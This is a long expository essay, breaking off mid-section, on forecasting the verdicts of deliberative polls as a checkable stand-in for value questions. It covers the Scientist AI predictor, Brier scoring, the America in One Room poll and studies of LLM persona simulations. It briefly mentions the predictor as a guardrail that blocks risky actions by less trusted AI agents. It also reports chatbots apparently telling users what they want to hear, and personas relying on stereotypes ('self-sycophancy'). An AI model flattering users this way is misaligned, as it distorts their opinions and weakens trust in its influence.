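# Forecasting deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies as a checkable stand-in for answers to value questions

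## Replacing a value question with a forecast of a panel's verdict

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are ways to find out what members of the public conclude about a political or moral question after studying and discussing it. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lottery that meets over several sessions and votes on recommendations. A citizens' jury is a smaller version, usually one to three dozen people who meet for a few days. All of these are panels, meaning groups convened to deliberate and then reach a verdict.

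A panel's verdict is an event with a date and a vote count, so a probability stated beforehand can be scored against it. The question of whether the law should let people accept payment for a kidney is only partly factual. Predictions can be scored on the factual parts, such as how many donors die in surgery and how much shorter the waiting list would become. But two people who agreed on every such fact could still disagree about payment, and no further observation would show which of them was right. Their remaining disagreement is over a value question, which the proposal replaces with a factual one: how likely is a panel, convened under fixed rules, to approve of payment?

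### The Scientist AI and its treatment of values

This idea fits most naturally into a design called the Scientist AI. Its main proponent is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and scientific director of the non-profit LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explains the world from observations and has no goals of its own. One component generates theories to account for the data, and another answers questions by stating probabilities. One suggested use is as a guardrail, which would estimate the harm that might follow from an action proposed by another, less trusted AI and block the action if the risk was too high.

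Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the question-answering part a formal definition. Their Predictor takes a pair of statements, x and y, and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true given x. The target of training is the Bayesian posterior

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where P_0 is a prior over possible causal accounts of the world and D_n is a fixed dataset. Conditioning on the data shifts weight towards the accounts that explain it well. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone acts on its answers, a property they call consequence-invariance.

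The statement y has to assert something about the world that is either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" qualifies, but "Red is the best color" does not, so the data pipeline turns it into a report that a certain person prefers red. It treats moral claims the same way, recording that somebody said torture is wrong, with the source and date, rather than recording the wrongness of torture as a fact. Bengio and his co-authors see this as a way of staying neutral, since philosophers who dispute whether moral sentences can be true can still agree that someone uttered one. The drawback is that there is "no guarantee of convergence to the moral truth", if there is such a truth. Their argument for the Predictor's accuracy covers only determinate claims.

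The design also requires the system, whenever a source asserts x, to estimate the probability that x is true. Taken literally, this would include claims such as "torture is wrong". Many measurements bear on whether the Earth is flat, but nothing comparable bears on whether torture is wrong. Whether the system gave 0.99 or 0.6, no later observation would count against its answer. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Bengio concedes that there is no ground truth to train on for most topics people would like such a system to address. His first example is what people actually want.

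Value questions arise again at the guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026), a restatement of the scheme, gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. The Predictor can estimate what the patch would do, but someone still has to decide which effects count as harm and how large a chance of them is tolerable. Bengio and colleagues leave both decisions to the human designers, who describe the harmful event in ordinary language and set the threshold. Whether they have described the right event is a normative question that the paper does not resolve. In the earlier paper, Bengio and colleagues had already doubted that anyone could formally state the difference between right and wrong without listing every case. In the interview, Bengio says that society should set the threshold by deciding how much risk it will take for each kind of harm.

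Society has no routine way of making thousands of such decisions. Panels are a candidate, but each one takes months to organise. Forecasting what a panel would decide takes almost no time or money once the Predictor exists, which is the proposal's whole attraction. The proposal is an inference from the design rather than part of it, since Bengio and his co-authors specify who should make the normative choices but do not discuss convened panels. If the Predictor can put a probability on rain in Montreal on a given day in 2030, it can also put one on "more than half of a panel of 200 Canadians votes to accept this risk" on that day. Neither outcome is known now, but anyone will be able to check both when the day comes.

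Two features of the design would limit the use of these forecasts. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, suggests barring public users from asking about the behaviour of agents, so that they cannot ask how an expert chemist would synthesise a drug. A panel's vote is also the behaviour of agents, so under that rule only people with privileged access could ask for a forecast of it. Consequence-invariance also restricts what engineers may do with the results. If a forecast proves badly wrong, they may add the panel's vote to a larger dataset for the next round of training, but they may not choose among versions of the current Predictor according to how well each did after deployment. Outsiders could still track the forecasts' accuracy.

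### From "is it right?" to a question with a result

Take the kidney question and suppose that someone wants to make it forecastable. Six choices are needed, and the figures that follow are invented.

The organiser first chooses the population, say adults living in Canada. This choice is already contentious, because the organiser could instead draw the panel from patients waiting for a transplant, or from people in countries whose poor might become the donors. The organiser then selects 200 people by lottery from a register of addresses, balancing the sample by age, sex, region and schooling.

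A panel's size affects how predictable its verdict is. Suppose that 52 per cent of all Canadian adults would favour payment if they went through the process. The chance of a majority in favour would then be about 89 per cent for a panel of 1,000, 69 per cent for a panel of 200, and only 56 per cent for a jury of 15. These figures treat the votes as independent, but people who have spent two weekends in conversation do not vote independently, so the real spread could be larger. Even someone who knew Canadian opinion perfectly could not be certain of the verdict. This limit on any predictor's accuracy is called the noise ceiling, and it is lowest for small panels and close questions.

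The third choice is the protocol. The members read thirty pages vetted by both supporters and opponents of payment. They meet for two weekends in moderated groups of ten, question surgeons, economists and former donors, and then vote by secret ballot. The fourth choice is the exact wording: "Parliament should allow a public agency to pay living kidney donors a fixed sum." An organiser who asked instead whether people should be free to sell their organs might well get fewer votes for the same policy. The fifth is a deadline for the vote, 30 November 2027, because opinion drifts and a transplant scandal could change it overnight. The last is the rule for deciding the result. The answer is yes if more than half of all ballots say yes, with abstentions counted in the total. If fewer than 150 members stay to the end, the question is void and nobody scores forecasts on it.

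A predictor can state, for instance, a probability of 0.35 that a majority of the panel will vote yes. This is not a judgment on kidney payments, and it does not mean that the predictor expects 35 per cent of the panel to vote yes. A predictor that expected 48 per cent in favour, give or take several points, could give the same probability. If the size of the majority matters, one can also ask for a distribution over the share of yes votes.

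The organiser still makes several value judgments in choosing the population, the briefing and the wording. But these are in writing before anyone votes, so critics can attack them one by one, which is hard to do with only a number assigned to "payment is permissible".

A deliberative poll is the best kind of panel for this purpose, because its questions are fixed in advance and its first survey supplies a baseline forecast that opinion will not change. A predictor that cannot beat this baseline adds nothing to an ordinary opinion poll. A citizens' assembly may draft its own recommendations, in which case the forecaster does not know in advance what wording the members will vote on. The organiser can avoid this problem by fixing a few propositions at the start, though this somewhat limits the assembly's freedom.

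### Panels that will meet and panels that only could

If the panel is already scheduled, the forecast is an ordinary one that can be checked against the panel's verdict in November 2027. But forecasting only scheduled panels is of little use, since anyone who convenes a panel gets the verdict itself and no longer needs the forecast. The savings come from using forecasts in place of panels that are never convened.

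If a panel has not been convened, the forecast is about how it would vote if it were, and no observation can settle that directly. It is even somewhat unclear what a correct answer would be, because the panel's description leaves open which 200 people the lottery picks, who moderates, and what is in the news that week. The correct answer is therefore best treated as a probability, the share of all panels fitting the description that would vote yes, rather than a single yes or no.

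The chance that a panel will actually meet discourages careless or dishonest forecasts. The predictor answers a large number of questions, and an auditor picks some of them by lottery and convenes those panels. The worked example later covers what such an audit can establish. The lottery is essential because governments, left to themselves, convene panels on questions that are prominent or politically stuck, and a good record on those may be weak evidence of accuracy on the rest. The predictor must also be unable to tell which questions the auditor will draw, or its operators could take care over those and neglect the others.

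A forecast can also spoil its own test by influencing the result. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio gives the example of an election. If voters trust the machine, they may vote for whichever candidate it predicts will win, and then either prediction would have come true. Panel members who read that a trusted system gives their proposal a 90 per cent chance might likewise go along with it. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the system could make its predictions for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. A simpler remedy for a panel is to seal the forecast until the members have voted. That works for a single panel, but it would not stop people from picking up the overall pattern of a thousand forecasts that were already guiding policy.

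### Idealised reflection

The idea that the right answer is the one somebody would reach under better conditions is much older than this method. In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth analysed moral statements as claims about how an ideal observer would react. His observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine them all, is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together.

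Bengio and colleagues call their Predictor "disinterested", meaning that it has no stake in what its answers bring about. The word could lead readers to confuse it with Firth's observer, which also has no stake but does approve and disapprove of things. Firth's theory is about those reactions. The Predictor has no such reactions and can only estimate somebody else's.

Nobody can convene Firth's ideal observer, so a forecast of its verdict could never be checked against a result. The original kidney question has the same problem, as does extrapolated volition on a larger scale. The panel of 200 Canadians is a far humbler standard. Its members know only what is in thirty pages and whatever they thought to ask, they get tired on Sunday afternoon, and a forceful talker may sway a table of ten. The panel's one advantage over the ideal observer is that someone can convene it and compare its verdict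 with the forecast.

How much the shortfall matters depends on what the panel is for. Someone who thinks the ideal verdict is the right answer will treat the panel as a measuring instrument with unknown error, and can look for signs of that error. If a two-day panel and a ten-day panel reach opposite verdicts on the same question, the shorter one was not close to where reflection leads. If they agree, that is mildly encouraging, though both may share a blind spot that no amount of discussion among the same sort of people would remove. James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, claims more modestly that it shows what the public would think under good conditions for thinking. Others value a panel because its members are a fair sample of the people who must live with the decision. On that view, the panel's resemblance to an ideal observer hardly matters, but it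 is unclear whether a forecast of the panel's vote has any of the panel's standing.

*A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), by Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, describes its aim as building towards coherent extrapolated volition with language models. Its examples of value questions begin with ones that chatbots already face, such as whether to refuse a racist joke or what to say to someone who asks about abortion. They go on to what research to pursue and which drugs are safe to approve. Factual and value questions are rarely easy to separate, as the drug example shows. A predictor can be wrong about how often a migraine drug damages the liver, while a panel could vote on what rate of damage is too high for a drug that relieves migraine.

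### Two ways of producing the forecast

In a direct forecast, the predictor states a probability for the verdict without simulating the panel. It may use any relevant evidence, such as polls on kidney donation, how far opinion moved at earlier panels, and the strength of the arguments in the briefing. In a persona simulation, a language model answers as each of many invented or real citizens in turn, perhaps after being given the briefing and exchanging views with the other personas, and a program adds up the answers. Running the simulation many times also gives a probability, which is the fraction of runs in which yes wins.

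Simulation is appealing because it produces reasons along with votes and lets one see how the simulated farmers differed from the simulated students. But the 200 personas are not separate sources of evidence, because they all come from one model. If that model understates support for payment among older people by ten points, it will do so in every run, and a hundred runs that all return a no will look like near-certainty even though they all contain the same mistake. Simulation is also in tension with the Scientist AI design. In the same interview, Bengio complains that one can only ask ordinary language models what some person would say, which may be deceptive, and a persona simulation consists entirely of such answers. The Scientist AI would have to explain why people vote as they do and derive a probability from the explanation, which is a direct forecast. Still, which method predicts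 real panels better is an empirical question, and the same score applies to both.

### Scoring: calibration and the Brier score

A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for its other probabilities. Calibration is necessary but easy to overrate. If panels approve 60 per cent of proposals, a predictor that gives every proposal a 60 per cent chance of approval is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish between proposals.

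The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to check weather forecasts, also rewards telling them apart. For N yes-or-no questions it is

B = (1/N) Σ (p_i − o_i)²,

where p_i is the stated probability of yes on question i, and o_i is 1 if the result was yes and 0 if it was no. Lower is better. Suppose that a predictor gives kidney payments 0.8, a sugar tax 0.3 and a lower voting age 0.6, and that the panels approve the first and reject the other two. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their mean is about 0.16. Answering 0.5 throughout would have scored 0.25. A bolder predictor that leaned the same way each time but rounded everything to certainty (1, 0 and 1) would have scored 0.33, worse than admitting ignorance, because of its single confident error.

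The score also gives a forecaster no reason to shade the truth. If the real chance of a yes is q and the predictor states p, its expected score on that question is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right disappears when p equals q, so a predictor gets the best expected score by stating the real chance. The second term is the noise ceiling, which depends only on the panel and which skill cannot reduce. In the example of 200 Canadians, with the country leaning 52 to 48 in favour, q was 0.69, so a flawless predictor would score about 0.21 on average, against 0.25 for someone who always answered 0.5. On close questions, an auditor needs many panels to tell an excellent predictor from a useless one. On lopsided questions, almost any predictor does well. A Brier score therefore means little unless one knows how hard the questions were and what the no-change forecast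 would have scored on them.

### What would have to be true

A forecast of a panel's verdict can stand in for an answer to a value question only if four conditions all hold.

The verdict has to be stable, meaning that a second panel under the same protocol, with different members and moderators, would usually favor the same side. If it wouldn't, the verdict depends mostly on chance, and the only correct forecast is a probability near one half.

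Forecasters must be able to predict the verdict better than an ordinary opinion poll does. Stability does not guarantee this, because deliberation might move every panel in the same direction for reasons that nobody sees until the members start talking.

Forecasts that succeed on the audited questions must also succeed on the rest. Choosing the audited questions by lottery gives good assurance of this for other questions in the same pool. It gives much less assurance about next year's questions, or about topics on which nobody has ever convened a panel, and those may be the ones where people most want help.

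For a forecast to stand in for an answer to a value question, the panel's verdict must also bear on what ought to be done. The Brier score measures only how accurate the forecasts are, so it can't show whether this condition holds. A predictor that forecast every verdict correctly would score just as well if the panels were ill-informed or unjust to people who had no seat on them.

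## America in One Room

In September 2019, a few months before the presidential primaries, 526 registered voters from all over the United States spent a long weekend at a hotel in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. James Fishkin and his colleagues ran this deliberative poll, called America in One Room. The participants' answers are now public, and other researchers have used them to test whether language models can reproduce the effect of deliberation on people's opinions.

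### The weekend in Dallas

NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited the voters from a standing panel it had assembled by random sampling. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that all but three of the 526 stayed to the end and filled in the final questionnaire, so other accounts, including the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room Results*, put the sample at 523. NORC also recruited a control group of 844 voters, who answered nearly the same questions over the same period but received no briefing and took part in no discussions. Any shift in opinion caused by that month's news would have appeared in the control group too.

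Before they saw any material, the participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Presidential candidates or other policymakers were promoting all of these at the time. A briefing booklet gave the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal, without naming who was promoting it. Experts with opposing views and a non-partisan advisory committee checked the booklet for balance, and short videos introduced the same arguments.

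The event ran from Thursday afternoon to Sunday lunchtime, in sessions of 90 minutes. The organisers randomly assigned people to moderated groups of about 13, which kept the same members throughout. On a topic such as immigration, a group would go through the arguments and agree on questions for a panel of experts who disagreed with one another. It could also send queries to neutral fact-checkers. The groups didn't vote by show of hands or have to reach a common position. Just before leaving, everyone rated the 47 proposals again in confidence.

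Fishkin's case for holding these discussions starts with the weak incentives of ordinary citizens. One voter among millions has almost no chance of changing a result, and so has little reason to study a policy or listen to its opponents. In a group of 13, each opinion carries some weight, and random assignment brings together people who disagree. Fishkin and colleagues also cite earlier deliberative polls that separated the effects of information and discussion. People who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all, so mailing out the booklet, though far cheaper, would probably not have the same effect.

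### Which way opinion moved

These are the average ratings that each party's supporters gave to eight of the proposals before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to stay | 3.30 → 2.44 | 7.90 → 5.32 |
| Keep protection for people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 |
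| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 8.90 → 9.06 | 3.70 → 4.54 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 |
| Give every newborn child a government-funded bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 |

Republicans changed their views most on immigration. The share who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, and the share who wanted undocumented immigrants to go home first fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Democrats changed their views most on ambitious economic programmes. Their support for the bond for newborns fell from 62 to 21 per cent over the weekend. They worried about the national debt, and about imposing a single minimum wage on places with very different conditions. The control group's views hardly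 changed.

Fishkin and colleagues separately analysed the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply. On each, at least 15 per cent of Democrats were at one extreme of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans were at the other, with most of each party leaning the same way as its extremists. The parties' averages moved closer on 22 of the 26. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of these changes as statistically significant, or 20 after a comparison with the control group. Among people who started at 0 or 10, the extremes of the scale, the two sides moved closer on all 26. *Deliberation Can Save Democracy*, an essay by the organisers in Persuasion, gives 26 out of 26 as the overall result, but the published figures support that only for people who started at the extremes. The essay also reports the same pattern in later polls on climate change and democratic reform.

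The parties sometimes drew closer without both moving toward the centre. On refugees, Democrats moved further from the centre, but Republicans moved more than twice as far in the same direction, so the gap shrank. Participants also felt warmer toward the other party afterwards. On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35, while the control group's ratings moved by less than a point. The rise was largest among people with the most extreme policy views, although a rating that starts at 5 has much more room to rise than to fall.

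Despite these large shifts, a forecaster who assumed no change would have named the right side of the midpoint for 43 of the 52 party averages on the 26 divisive proposals. Eight Republican averages and the Democratic average on bonds for newborns crossed the midpoint over the weekend. Party averages are only a rough guide to how a majority of the whole room would vote. Still, a forecaster who claims to understand deliberation has to show it mainly on the minority of questions where opinion changes sides, or by predicting the size of the shift.

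### What the public would think

These results don't establish Fishkin's claim that such a poll shows what the public would think under good conditions, because well over a hundred million registered voters never read the booklet, and nobody observed what they would have concluded from it.

The evidence supports some parts of this claim better than others. Random sampling gives good reason to expect that 523 other voters, in the same hotel with the same booklet, would have changed their views in roughly the same way, although only a repeat could confirm it. But sampling isn't evidence that they would have done so with a different booklet or different experts. And if the whole country deliberated, parties would be campaigning at the same time and reacting to what people were starting to say.

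A forecast of a panel's verdict depends only on whether the panel is repeatable, because the question specifies the booklet and the experts. This claim is smaller than Fishkin's and much easier to check. Anyone who wants to treat the forecast as the public's considered opinion must still defend the rest of his counterfactual, and the philosopher Cristina Lafont doubts that even a successful defense would give people who stayed at home a reason to defer to the panel.

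### What small groups do to their members

Discussion can also distort opinion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that discussion tends to move a group further in the direction it already leaned, which he called the "law of group polarization". He gave two reasons. If most members lean one way, most of the arguments they hear will too. People also compare themselves with those around them and adjust their views to match.

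Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll removes both causes. The booklet contains arguments on each side whatever the group thinks, moderators try to make sure all of them are heard, and the experts disagree in public. Because the final questionnaire is confidential, nobody has to declare a position in front of the group. On this view, the narrowing gap between the parties is evidence that the design works.

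The follow-up study, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024), complicates that reply. It combines each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0, the most liberal, to 10, the most conservative. Before the weekend, the average for the whole sample was on the liberal side of the midpoint in all five subject areas. By Sunday it had moved further from the midpoint in four of them: from 4.34 to 3.17 on immigration, from 3.87 to 2.87 on foreign policy, from 4.03 to 3.79 on health care and from 4.04 to 3.91 on the environment. On the economy it moved towards the midpoint, from 4.26 to 4.79.

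Four of the five shifts therefore went in the direction that Sunstein's law predicts from the group's starting views. In Dallas, the parties moved closer together while the participants as a whole moved further in the direction they already leaned. This does not show that social pressure was responsible, because the participants may have found the arguments on one side better. The economic result also shows that they could move against their initial leaning. A better test would compare groups that happened to start on opposite sides of the same proposal. If each group became more extreme in its own direction after reading the same booklet, the booklet could not be the explanation.

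Critics also worry about homogenisation, in which members of a group converge on one another's views regardless of merit, and about domination, in which the more confident or better-educated members sway the rest. Neither can be detected from averages by party across some forty groups. More than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, but other members could still have done so. A secret questionnaire spares people from voting under pressure, but it can't undo the effect of listening to a forceful group member for three days. Homogenisation would also make a second panel's result harder to predict, because the votes would not be independent.

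### Ten months and a year later

The organisers surveyed the participants and the controls again in July 2020, in the weeks before the November election, and after it. By July, most of the change in policy opinions had disappeared. The overall score, which had fallen from 4.14 to 3.87 over the weekend, was back up to 4.05. On immigration, where opinion had changed most, nearly three-quarters of the shift had disappeared. Fishkin and colleagues write that, compared with the control group's changes over the same ten months, the lasting effects on policy views "appear to wash out". Participants' warmer feelings towards the other party faded similarly.

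They do not regard this as a failure, since a panel gives its advice while the arguments are fresh and its members then go back to their usual friends and news sources. But the same 523 people held measurably different opinions in September and in July, so what these voters think after deliberating depends on when they are asked. Anyone who uses a forecast has to explain why the date it specifies is the right one.

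In October 2020, 59.5 per cent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, a gap of 28.2 points. The gap among the controls was 3.8 points. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Ten months after the event, participants were following the campaign more closely than the controls, knew more about who controlled Congress, and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth hearing.

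The weekend probably did not produce all of the voting gap, because the two groups differed from the start. Republicans made up about five percentage points more of the control group, and the controls scored 0.33 points more conservative on the policy scale, which is more than the 0.27 points that the participants moved during the event. These differences stayed about the same from one survey to the next, so dropout cannot explain the gap. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the controls, using people's party, background and opinions of both candidates before the event, and applied it to the participants. It predicted most of them well but underestimated support for Biden among people with scores between 3 and 5. This underestimate is better evidence of an effect than the raw gap, but it suggests a smaller effect, confined to moderate and moderately liberal voters. Persuasion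 reports a similar effect on voting after the organisers' 2021 poll on climate and energy.

### Personas with the same briefing

A persona simulation would forecast a deliberative poll by rerunning the weekend with a language model in place of the voters. Wali and Tayyab (2026) tried part of this in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, using their Deliberative Polling Diagnostic. They gave a model 13 attributes of each of the 526 participants, such as party, age, income and state, and had it answer the survey questions as that person. Then they added the balanced briefing to the prompt and asked again, without showing the model its earlier answers.

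Their main result concerns five statements about "those people", which they take to mean the opposing party. The model rated each statement from 0 to 10, and the average shifts were as follows.

| | Personas | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | – | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | 526 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 526 | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | −1.42 |
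| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | +0.02 |

Wali and Tayyab read a negative shift as a fall in hostility. On that reading, the humans became less hostile, while GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile. The Gemini, Claude and Llama personas moved in the same direction as the humans but five to seven times as far, and DeepSeek's hardly moved.

GPT-5.1 did better on the 47 policy proposals than on the five statements about opponents. It moved in the opposite direction to the humans on 12 of the proposals (26 per cent) and four of the statements. Its average shift on the proposals differed from the human average by 0.04 points, and Gemini's, on a smaller set of questions, by 0.28. These averages are weak evidence of skill, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Individual personas of all five models also shifted less than people did, with between half and three-quarters of their policy answers moving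 by less than a point, compared with a third of the human answers.

The headline comparison has a flaw in its arithmetic, which the shifts on the separate statements reveal.

| Statement | Humans | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| They just don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe some things that aren't true | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They are not thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
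| They have good reasons, but there are better ones on the other side | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| They are looking out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |

More agreement that opponents have good reasons means less hostility. Wali and Tayyab point this out, but their averages still use the raw figures, so the humans' increased agreement with that statement cancels much of their movement on the other four. Reversing the sign for that statement changes the human shift to −0.62, GPT-5.1's to +0.53 and Gemini's to −1.31. GPT-5.1 still moves in the opposite direction from the humans, while Gemini's shift drops from six and a half times the human shift to about twice. The multiples for Claude and Llama must also shrink, since they use the same human figure.

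It is also unclear whom the personas were rating. According to Fishkin and colleagues, the original questions were about people "who disagree with you strongly", but the prompt that Wali and Tayyab print mentions only "those people". Also, 200 of the 526 participants were independents, who have no opposing party, and GPT-5.1's shift was largest for them. When Wali and Tayyab left out the independents and named the opposing party, GPT-5.1's shift halved to +0.24 and Gemini's fell to −0.34. When they named the persona's own party instead, GPT-5.1's shift was negative (−1.09) and Gemini's was positive (+0.42). They conclude that each model relies on its own stereotype of a partisan instead of reasoning from the briefing. They call this self-sycophancy, but accept that the answers alone cannot establish what happens inside the model.

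A deeper problem is that the humans had three days of conversation and expert sessions, while the personas were only given a text. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, told Stanford News (2021) that participants got to know one another and developed empathy, and that attitudes shifted as people learned how a proposal would affect others in the room. One would expect that experience to change someone's answer to "they are not thinking clearly". Wali and Tayyab list the difference among their limitations, but it weakens their classification of the models more than they acknowledge. If people who receive only information barely change their minds, as the earlier polls suggested, then the right human benchmark for a persona given only a text may be almost no change. DeepSeek, which they mark as a failure for its rigidity, would then be the most accurate of the five models.

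They tried adding a discussion by inserting short comments from other personas into the prompt. GPT-5.1's shift fell from +0.50 to +0.17, closer to the humans, but Gemini's overshoot grew from 6.5 to 18 times the published human figure. In another experiment they replaced the briefing with encyclopaedia articles on pasta, chess and gardening, and both models shifted by −0.75. The unrelated articles made the personas more charitable, by a larger amount than the weekend in Dallas had made the humans, even on the corrected figure. More than half of Gemini's original shift could come simply from having a long text in the prompt.

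The results also come from only five models, tested under restrictive settings. Wali and Tayyab ran the tests in December 2025 and January 2026, and all five models are now some way behind the best available. Each had to reply with only a number, and the researchers switched off GPT-5.1's step-by-step reasoning and did not enable Claude's. Three of the five models answered for only 100 personas on 20 questions.

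None of these objections rescues the personas as forecasters of the real event, because a forecaster has to predict what people do after the whole weekend, however little of it the model gets to see. The fair comparison is with the no-change forecast. If opinion really moves by m and the model predicts a shift of p, the model has the smaller squared error only when

(p − m)² < m²,

which holds only if p has the same sign as m and is less than twice as large. On the five statements above, the mean squared error of the no-change forecast is 0.64. GPT-5.1's is 1.39 and Gemini's is 2.11. Anyone who used either model would have done better to assume that the weekend would change nothing.

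Wali and Tayyab suggest holding a small real poll first, rejecting any model that predicts shifts in the wrong direction, and scaling down the predictions of any model that overshoots. Multiplying all of Gemini's predicted shifts by 0.29 would cut its error to 0.34, well below that of the no-change forecast. But 0.29 is the multiplier that best fits these five answers, and almost all of the improvement comes from one of them. It is unknown whether the improvement would carry over to other statements or to another country's panel. Researchers have also simulated a South Korean panel on the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors, which provides a second case.

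### Deliberative polls as a standard for chatbots

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the same kind of data to evaluate chatbots' influence. Conversations with chatbots change people's political opinions. To tell good influence from bad without assuming which opinions are correct, the paper proposes comparing a chatbot's influence with that of a deliberative poll. If people who talk to a chatbot about a wealth tax change their minds in the same direction as people who deliberated about one, that counts in the chatbot's favour. If they move in a very different direction, someone should investigate.

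The argument for this standard is procedural. Conservatives and liberals will not agree on whether a chatbot should make people more supportive of a wealth tax, but they might agree that a balanced discussion is a fair way to form an opinion. A deliberative poll exposes participants to facts and objections they would otherwise miss. It also leaves the decision to them, since they change their minds mainly for reasons they accept. The paper argues only for a presumption in favour of influence that resembles this, and it advises against training models to match the polls' results.

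Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Nine came from America in One Room, all on taxes and benefits. Another 20 came from its two successors, on climate and voting, and the remaining 36 came from a Meta-sponsored forum on how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and asked each for their views on one group of proposals before and after a conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with the chatbot, while the rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. The average conversation about policy lasted ten minutes.

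About 44 per cent of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. On the questions about American politics, individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points, up or down. The average shifts on the 65 proposals correlated with those in the original polls, for the political questions (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no such correlation among people who had talked about travel. The six models had nearly the same effects.

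Disagreement did not shrink, however. In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points, whereas after the chatbot conversations it widened by 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The overall spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 points, but the difference from the control group was not significant. The researchers suspect that chatbots tell people what they want to hear more readily than a political opponent would. If so, the average opinion can move as it does in a deliberative poll without participants encountering people who disagree with them, and that encounter is much of the reason for trusting such a poll. A benchmark that measures only average shifts would not detect that the encounter was missing.

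Any flaws in the polls also affect the benchmark. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to choose what goes into a briefing, and that the ideal behind the method is a Western liberal one. They left out America in One Room's immigration questions because the facts had changed too much since 2019, which suggests that such a benchmark lasts only a few years. If a chatbot gave people an important fact that the briefing had missed, and their views moved in the opposite direction from the poll's as a result, the benchmark would give the chatbot a lower score even though it might have done better than the poll.

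DeliberationBench is also relevant to forecasting, although that was not its purpose. A ten-minute conversation costs very little compared with flying 500 people to Dallas, and the opinion shifts it produces carry some information about the shifts that deliberation produces. Unlike a persona simulation, it uses real people, so nobody has to guess their starting opinions. The p-value of 0.02 makes it unlikely that the correlation is due to chance, but it doesn't measure how closely shifts after a conversation predict shifts after deliberation, or whether a forecast based on them would beat the assumption of no change. The proposals are also less varied than their number suggests, since three of them are for the same voting system in congressional, state and local elections. To find out whether short conversations can forecast a panel's verdict, someone would have to run them before the panel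 meets, turn the results into stated probabilities, and score those against the verdict.

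## The Shin-Kori reactor poll

In 2017, a deliberative poll of 471 South Koreans decided whether their country would finish building two nuclear reactors. Unlike the voters who met in Dallas, they had a decision to make, because the president had promised to follow the poll's result. In 2026 a team of Korean researchers reran the poll with language models in place of the citizens and compared the two polls at each stage.

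### The panel and its verdict

Moon Jae-in took office in May 2017 having promised to phase out nuclear power and to cancel two reactors under construction, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, near the south-eastern city of Ulsan. They were then 28.8 per cent complete and had already cost about $1.4 billion, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017). Almost 4 million people lived within 30 kilometres of the site, and an earthquake of magnitude 5.8 had struck less than 50 kilometres away the year before. When critics objected to the wasted money and lost jobs, Moon handed the decision to a deliberative poll. The state-run operator suspended work for three months, which it expected to cost about $88 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

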